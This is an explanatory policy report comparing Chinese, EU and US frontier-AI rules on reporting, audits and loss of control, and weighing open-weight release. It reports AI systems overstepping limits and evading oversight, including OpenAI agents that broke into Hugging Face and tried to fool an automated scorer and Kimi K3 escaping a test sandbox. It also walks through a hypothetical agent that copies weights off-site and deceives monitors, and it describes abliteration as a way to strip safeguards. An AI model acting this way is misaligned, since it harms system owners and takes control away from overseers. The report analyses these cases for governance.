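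TC260 seems to accept that its work on the hardest risks is unfinished. Version 3.0 calls for active research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks, which implies that such rules don't yet exist. Countermeasures for application risks take up about three pages of the Chinese text, while those for derivative risks take up about one, plus material in the appendices on agents and trustworthy AI. China's 2025 guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

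### The 2026 rules for agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They should tell users about the decisions an agent makes by itself, and users should have the final say. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, notes that as a policy document, it shows companies what regulators expect but is not itself a law.

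The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers to an agent that exceeds its instructions or stops responding to its operator. This is much closer to the "control incident" in the October practices from US agencies than to the permanent loss of control described in the International AI Safety Report.

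Chinese authorities have also approved a project to write a mandatory national standard for agents, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. Standard setters have published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Concordia AI belongs to WG9, so Tse knows the work well but also has a stake in it.

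A 90-page report that TC260 published in spring 2026 suggests what the mandatory standard may contain. It covers 11 threats to agents' perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China, which Concordia AI publishes, says the report concentrates on near-term problems such as leaked data, misused tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. The report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the standard follows this report, it could make ordinary agents considerably safer but do little about models that help build their successors.

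Senior officials are also thinking about frontier models. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about such models escaping sandboxes and attacking real systems. Turning this into a rule would mean regulating how developers test models before release, including tests the public never hears about.

### Ideology, chips and whose control

TC260's framework lists many risks that would be unusual in an American company's framework. Version 1.0 includes threats to "ideological security", the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", and "information cocoons", in which personalised content cuts people off from other views. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 keeps all three and also lists damage to cultural diversity and strain on China's carbon goals.

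Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. They also note that, for the Communist Party, an AI system outside human control would also be outside the party's control. "Human control" therefore has a political meaning in China as well as a technical one. A chatbot that obeys every user and shuts down on command could still count as a risk if it discussed forbidden subjects, and a heavily censored model might still be able to break out of a sandbox.

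The framework has listed foreign export controls as a risk since version 1.0. In version 3.0, TC260 accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It classes this as an inherent risk of AI, in the same group as vulnerabilities in chips and software. A chip shortage can interrupt a service, but it isn't a flaw in the technology, and the entry reads more like a complaint about US trade policy. TC260 does not object to export controls in general, since in version 1.0 it tells Chinese developers to comply with them when supplying models abroad.

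### Roadmap, diplomacy or development first

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 mainly as a roadmap for China's own standards bodies, ministries and developers. Version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge signs of an international purpose, including the official English translation, but think China was offering other countries an example to follow rather than preparing a particular agreement.

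The diplomatic reading fits version 3.0 better than it fitted version 2.0. The day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesman cited the new version when reporters asked about warnings from the US AI industry, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Xi was due to visit Washington later that month. The fourth principle now also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. But diplomats can use a document that regulators also take seriously, so this isn't strong evidence against the domestic reading.

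A third reading is that development still comes first. In a single sentence of version 3.0, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, makes innovation the first priority, and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. Officials could quote it to argue for either development or safety. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development in both rhetoric and practice. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards and state oversight can contain. In May 2026 a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had put AI safety up for discussion but hadn't made up its mind about it.

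The roadmap reading is best supported for labelling, risk grading and agents, where standards have followed or are on the way. For the most serious dangers, the evidence so far favours the third reading, because TC260 describes them more vividly in each version while the concrete rules deal mostly with products in use. The mandatory agent standard will be a good test of whether China will give up commercial gain to keep AI under control. It will have done so if the standard applies to models that a developer uses only internally and lets a regulator delay a profitable product.

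## Legal duties and voluntary pledges in the EU and the United States

Unlike TC260's framework, the EU's AI Act and the laws of three US states place binding duties on companies that build frontier models. Companies that breach these duties can be fined, though the amounts vary greatly. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary pledges, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026.

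### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, systemic risks include loss of control over a model, and companies must assess and mitigate them.

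The details are in a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, explains that signing the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act, and needs another way to show that it does.

According to CSET, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code lists self-replication and self-improvement, the two dangers in the Asilomar principles, among the possible sources of a loss of control, so European regulators can ask about both.

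AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a procedure in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, analyses the risk its model poses, and adds safeguards until the risk is below that level. The company documents its general method in a framework and the results for each model in a model report. It must send the model report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, before putting the model on the market (ALLAI, 2025), but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

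The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including cases where a model exfiltrates its own weights. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

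### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later training counts towards the total, so a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold.

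Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

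SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". This definition excludes an escape that could do only minor damage. It also excludes the gradual, passive loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that doesn't happen in a single incident.

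New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding than California's because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

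New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it, and charges the large developers for the office's running costs. Legislators dropped provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

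The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

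The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict audit rules. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

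### What the six companies promised

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
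2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is a significant promise for OpenAI to sign after the attack on Hugging Face. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models the public never sees.

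The accord has no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't require companies to tell the government anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a team to spend months inside its offices while another paid for a two-day review, and both could claim to have kept the promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

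The federal government can also examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, under a voluntary review set out in an executive order of 2 June 2026, Newsday (2026) reports. The government hadn't published the framework for these reviews by 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president to release it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or whether a bad result has any consequences.

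The main terms compare as follows:

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations, mostly large ones | Same as California | Same as California | The six signatories |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
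| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Board committee |
| Regular independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Promised, with no set method |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |

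All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### An agent copies files to an outside server

Suppose a large developer in California has customers in New York, Illinois and the EU. Its staff run experiments with a research agent built on an unreleased frontier model. One weekend the agent runs short of storage and, without being told to, copies some files to a server outside the company. The staff find out at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three state laws are in force.

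If the company has to report the incident, it must notify New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, the EU's AI Office by Saturday, and California by 16 March. Whether the company has to report depends on what the agent copied, whether the agent hid the transfer, and whether anyone was hurt.

| What happened | EU code | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied ordinary project files and hid nothing | Only if the breach is serious | No |
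| It copied its model's weights and hid nothing | Probably | No |
| It also deceived the company's monitors | Probably, because of the weights | Only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Someone was injured as a result | Probably | Yes |

The states require a report about stolen or exfiltrated weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap because a copy of the weights on an outside server might do nothing for a month and then become impossible to find, and a report would be most useful during that month.

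The rule on deception is broader because it applies even when nobody is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to produce that behaviour. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A company that considers the model too weak to cause a catastrophe could decide in good faith not to report the deception.

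The states also require a report when a "loss of control" causes death or injury, but none of them defines the term. If a court used the International AI Safety Report's definition, the company would not have to report a loss of control as long as it could recover the files and stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues' definition would cover many more cases.

The states don't exempt internal deployment, and their incident forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The EU's position is less clear, because the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. If the agent ran on a model the company already sold there, the code would clearly apply. An unreleased model is a harder case, although the code does require companies to protect the weights of such models.

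Under the accord, the company's internal team should fix the fault and the board committee should hear about it. The accord doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside, and the state laws don't require it to tell the owner of the outside server. The October practices from US agencies do recommend notifying the owners of compromised systems.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these definitions leave to interpretation. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the rule on deception is most likely to apply. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue either that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring or that it was only part of a test. The attack was the most serious AI incident of the year, but California's law may therefore not have required a report on it.

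A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its agents were responsible for the attack, but then disclosed it the next day, well within a 72-hour limit. Under these deadlines, a company is penalised only for delays after it notices an incident.

### Holding companies to their own plans

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the earlier laws generally rely on developers' own documents and self-reporting. Critics can fairly question what such laws add, since the largest companies had already published frameworks voluntarily.

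Under all three state laws, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment.

The same rule may encourage companies to promise less. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to test every new model for self-replication in at least 100 runs, while another commits only to "consider appropriate testing". If each does 60 runs, only the first has violated its framework. The states do require frameworks to address certain subjects, including thresholds, but they don't specify how low the thresholds must be.

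A company can also change its plan. California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the company could still remove a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

The Illinois audit deals with part of the problem. An auditor could check whether the first developer did 100 runs, and must assess in detail whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. But the audit measures compliance with the law and the company's framework, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that set dangerously high thresholds and stayed within them.

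The EU goes further, since a company that signs the code must keep reducing risk until it reaches a level the company has defined as acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that level. So the criticism is largely right about the American laws and only partly right about the European one. How far the EU's approach differs in practice depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to dispute a company's assessment.

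A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so a company might rationally pay it to avoid delaying a profitable model. But the law doesn't specify how to count violations, and a company that failed to send four quarterly summaries might face four penalties.

### The cost to innovation

In May, President Trump postponed signing a similar executive order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. Companies make the same argument about binding rules, which take up engineers' time and may give an advantage to competitors in countries without such rules.

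The state laws impose limited delay because none of them requires approval before a release, and a company may publish its transparency report on the same day as the model. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for future regulation "without freezing a technology" that many people consider economically important. According to California State Senate material from SB 53's author, the bill creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

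Compliance would take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. If the paperwork, staff and audits cost $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while one just over the $500 million threshold would spend about 2%. The threshold protects start-ups, but it could discourage a medium-sized company from training a frontier model. Shared materials, such as METR's (2025) template framework based on the EU code, can reduce the cost.

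Levi and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, worry about a patchwork of state laws, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for now, because a developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. A fourth state with a different definition of a frontier model would make this much harder.

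Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared it in the Daily Herald to the rules for cars and air travel. Governments made those technologies safer without banning them, but they did it by setting standards themselves. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. If aviation is the model, the Illinois law is a cautious beginning rather than a heavy burden.

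### Enforcement and Congress

In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. If an AI agent broke into a company's server, the company could not sue under these laws, although it might have a claim under others. The main penalties for failing to report also apply only to large developers, so a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents in all three states but is not subject to those penalties if it fails to.

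The public will learn little about individual cases. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous, combined figures each year. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, one company could be responsible for most of the incidents, and the totals might not show it.

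Federal agencies could act without a new AI law. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can already act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised safeguards it didn't use might have more to fear from the commission than from a state's $1 million fine.

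Congress could replace the state laws. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has sections on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, which are also the main elements of the Illinois law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law could therefore strengthen or weaken the rules, depending on whether it overrode the states' duties and how much it put in their place.

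The states have also prepared for federal rules that fall short of a full law. California may accept a federal guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the document is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the document but failed to meet it would then break California law. The voluntary October practices could become binding in this way if California judged them strict enough. Illinois accepts federal rules only if they also require independent audits.

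## Open development: its benefits and the risks of release

Laws and pledges like these put duties on developers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights has little control over what happens to the model afterwards. The benefit of publishing them is that outsiders can study and adapt the model without asking permission.

### Open weights, open-source software and open research

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and pass on. A programmer who finds a fault can see which lines cause it and propose a fix for every user to install. Outsiders can't read the weights of an open-weight model as a programmer reads code, and they often can't rebuild the model from scratch because the developer keeps the training data and training code private. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided that an AI system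 should count as open source only if its developer also shares its code and detailed information about its training data.

Licences also vary in how much they restrict use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the weights of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as unrestricted and those of Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use. These restrictions do little to stop people who are willing to break the licence.

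Open research means publishing methods and results, with or without a model. The company with the coding agent could publish the weights of the agent's model, the program around the model, or a paper on how it trained the model. The paper might help a rival that had its own engineers and chips, and the program would help anyone who already had a suitable model. Only the weights would give a stranger a working copy of the model, and most arguments about "open-source AI" are about releasing weights.

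### What people gain from open weights

Outsiders can check an open-weight model without the developer's permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, downloaded the model's weights and ran them on servers it controlled. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private software-engineering test that CAISI had built, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. But to measure the full ability of closed US models, CAISI needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have obtained without the developers' help.

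Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. A researcher who suspects that a model is concealing something may need to record its internal activations as it runs, or retrain it and see what changes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, some work by the institute's Model Transparency team requires such access. The experiments in which Qwen models copied themselves also depended on public weights.

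Open models can be much cheaper to use. AISI compared two models' costs on security tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The lower price helps criminals as well as users such as universities. Users of an open-weight model also know that it won't change or disappear, because the developer can't alter or withdraw their copies.

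There is less evidence of a wider economic benefit. The Centre for Future Generations' 2025 report *Beyond the binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but notes that few studies have looked at open-weight AI. Ordinary software is an imperfect guide to open-weight AI because most programs run on cheap computers, while a large AI model needs expensive chips.

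Advocates also hope that openness will keep a few companies from controlling AI. In *Paris AI Action Summit*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues for AI that dominant companies can't restrict and that isn't concentrated in one part of the world. Published weights protect a business whose supplier might raise prices or cut off its country. But few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so everyone else depends on them for the next one. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations described Meta as the major US developer that had most consistently favoured open weights, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an online service. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more than the power to decide what gets built.

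### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Using AI, they finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the passwords and other credentials in the records left the company.

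A company selling a closed model could avoid blocking security teams' requests by vetting the teams in advance, as OpenAI now does for GPT-6 Cyber. But a team would still have to send its attack records and credentials to an outside company. In this case that company might have been OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack.

Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes the bolder claim in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, calls this overstated. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week,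 as a ransomware gang can.

Delangue's argument fits organisations like his own, which have security engineers and enough computing power to run a large model. Papadatos's argument fits most other organisations, because even a very effective defence is of little use to, for example, a hospital that takes a year to install it.

### What nobody can undo after release

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can correct it or switch the model off for every customer. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses such options when it publishes the weights. It can't monitor every copy for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards on downloaded copies, or recall those copies.

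Anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards or use abliteration, a method that finds and deletes the pattern inside the model that leads it to refuse. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study in which this happened when users retrained models for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had gaps even before anyone tampered with them. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose.

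Investigators could reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents did in July because OpenAI had kept records. Nobody will ever have such records for every copy of an open-weight model, or even know how many copies there are. An order to shut the model down would stop only the copies whose owners obeyed it. If an open-weight system began copying itself, taking its weights off public websites might slow it down, but any existing copy could still make more.

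Moonshot ran into this problem with Kimi K3, the Chinese model that escaped from a sandbox in a test reported in August 2026. The US firm Frontier Security ran the test using sandbox software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. According to RANE (2026), the model exploited a network misconfiguration in the software. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that it could then reach information outside the test environment. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites.

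This was much milder than the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI could pause its model and monitor it more closely afterwards. Moonshot had already published K3's weights, so it could only issue a better version and hope people switched to it.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

In February 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about open development on a panel. Fu is a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Her own institute published a short account of the exchange, CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. Fu said that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix safety problems promptly, and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models worried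 her more. As a full argument, this needs three premises:

1. People find a model's faults sooner when outsiders can examine it.
2. They then correct those faults in the copies that people use.
3. The hidden faults of closed models are more dangerous than anything openness adds.

Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models. His argument also needs three premises:

1. Some people want to use AI to do serious harm.
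2. Publishing a capable model gives them an ability they could not easily get elsewhere.
3. Defenders with the same model can't prevent as much harm as the attackers cause.

Bengio conceded that openness makes problems easier to find, so he and Fu disagreed mainly about whether that is enough to make release the safer choice.

For misuse, the weakest part of Fu's argument is the assumption that people will correct the faults they find. Users of ordinary software install a corrected version because they want to be safe, but a criminal whose model helps with break-ins has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

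Publishing a security fix can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The model used Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks against six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to build and needed only one click from the victim.

Bengio's argument is stronger on misuse, but how strong depends on which models criminals already have. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 gains little from a second model of equal ability. Defenders also sometimes get more from an open model than from a closed one, as Hugging Face did.

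Fu's complaint about opacity is more persuasive when the danger is loss of control. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that outsiders could not download and examine. But a company can let outside evaluators examine a model without releasing it to the public, as OpenAI has since agreed to do. Finding a dangerous tendency in an open model also doesn't remove it from copies already running.

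In this case, a careless user is enough for Bengio's argument to hold, even if nobody is malicious. Suppose 100,000 people run agents on an open-weight model, and one in 10,000 gives their agent money and passwords and never checks on it. There would then be ten unsupervised agents, however careful the developer and the other users are.

The most capable models are usually closed when they first appear, so until open models catch up, the systems that would be hardest to bring back under control are held by companies that have security teams and can switch them off.

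Fu makes a good case for letting outsiders inspect frontier models, but not for publishing their weights. Bengio's case against publishing depends on how much a particular release would increase the danger.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) put the idea at the centre of the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who considers a release dangerous to compare it with what people can already do, for example with a search engine, and to take existing defences into account.

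Suppose experts estimate the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack on a power grid at 2.0% without a release and 2.6% with it. The release then adds 0.6 percentage points, making such an attack 30% more likely. Critics can fairly blame the release for that increase but not for the whole 2.6%, and the developer cannot dismiss the increase just because attacks were already possible.

Now suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, and five developers in turn publish models that each add 0.6. Every release passes, because the regulator compares it with a world that already contains the earlier ones. After the fifth release, the yearly chance has risen from 2.0% to 5.0%, and the chance of at least one attack over ten years has risen from about 18% to about 40%. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every release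 with the original 2.0%. With a limit of one point in total, the first model would pass, but the second would not, because it would bring the yearly chance to 3.2%.

Test results for real models show a similar pattern. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps. Two more advances as large as K3's would bring an open model level with those US models, although no single release would look drastically more capable than the one before. The simulated network has no active defenders, so nobody knows how many real attacks each extra step would make possible.

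Marginal risk is also an unreliable measure when developers expect one another to release their models. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully claim that its release adds no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. If both release their models for that reason, the risk rises and neither company accepts responsibility for it.

If developers count only the risk that a release adds, they should also count only the benefit it adds. If a hospital can already analyse attacks privately with GLM-5.2, a slightly better model improves its defences only slightly. A company that counts all the benefits of open models, but only the extra risk from its own model, will nearly always conclude that it should release the model.

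### The months before open models catch up

Closed models usually reach a given level of ability first, and open ones follow some months later. Several organisations have measured this lag.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
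| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 only | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

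Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that Epoch AI and CAISI both test models in simple, standard setups. Developers train models to work inside particular coding tools, so the lag in everyday use could differ.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose a new closed model can find security flaws in the software that runs hospital scanners. The software's maker takes 30 days to get access to the model and find the flaws, and 45 days to write and test the fixes. The hospital then needs 60 days to install them without interrupting treatment, for a total of 135 days. If open models lag by seven months, the hospital finishes about 75 days before one can find the same flaws, but if they lag by four months, it finishes about two weeks after one can.

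The experiment with GLM-5.3 suggests that even the longer lag may not be enough. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a weaker model may be able to exploit a flaw it could not have found. The hospital could then be exposed throughout the 60 days it spends installing the fixes. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes to users at almost the same time as they publish them, and hospitals can reduce it by practising faster updates before they need them.

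In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would bring open models to the same level between August and November, though AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict this. Kimi K3 had not reached that level in July. When AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

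To prepare for AI systems that escape human control, companies that rent out chips would have to learn to recognise a system renting servers for itself, and decide who may shut it down at short notice. They would have limited time to do this, because once such systems can run on consumer hardware, copies could run in people's homes, where no hosting company could find them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models of at most a year earlier.

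All of this applies only to dangers that defenders can reduce within months. AISI's measurements cover only cybersecurity, so they don't show how long open models will take to catch up in biology. Preparing a biological defence, such as a new vaccine, may take much longer than changing software.

### How the rules treat open models

The EU's AI Act partially exempts free and open-source models. Their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators and customers that is required for other general-purpose models. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

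The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties to assess and reduce risk as one that keeps them private, but it can't add safeguards to other people's copies. It therefore has to do nearly all of this work before release.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the amount of compute used in training is an increasingly poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the threshold at about 2.1 × 10^25, yet the original version scores 126 on Epoch's index of capabilities and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, and it will probably have to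 do so if it wants the strict duties to cover leading open models. Kimi K2.5 is even further below the threshold in the US state laws, which is 10^26 operations, or 17 times its total.

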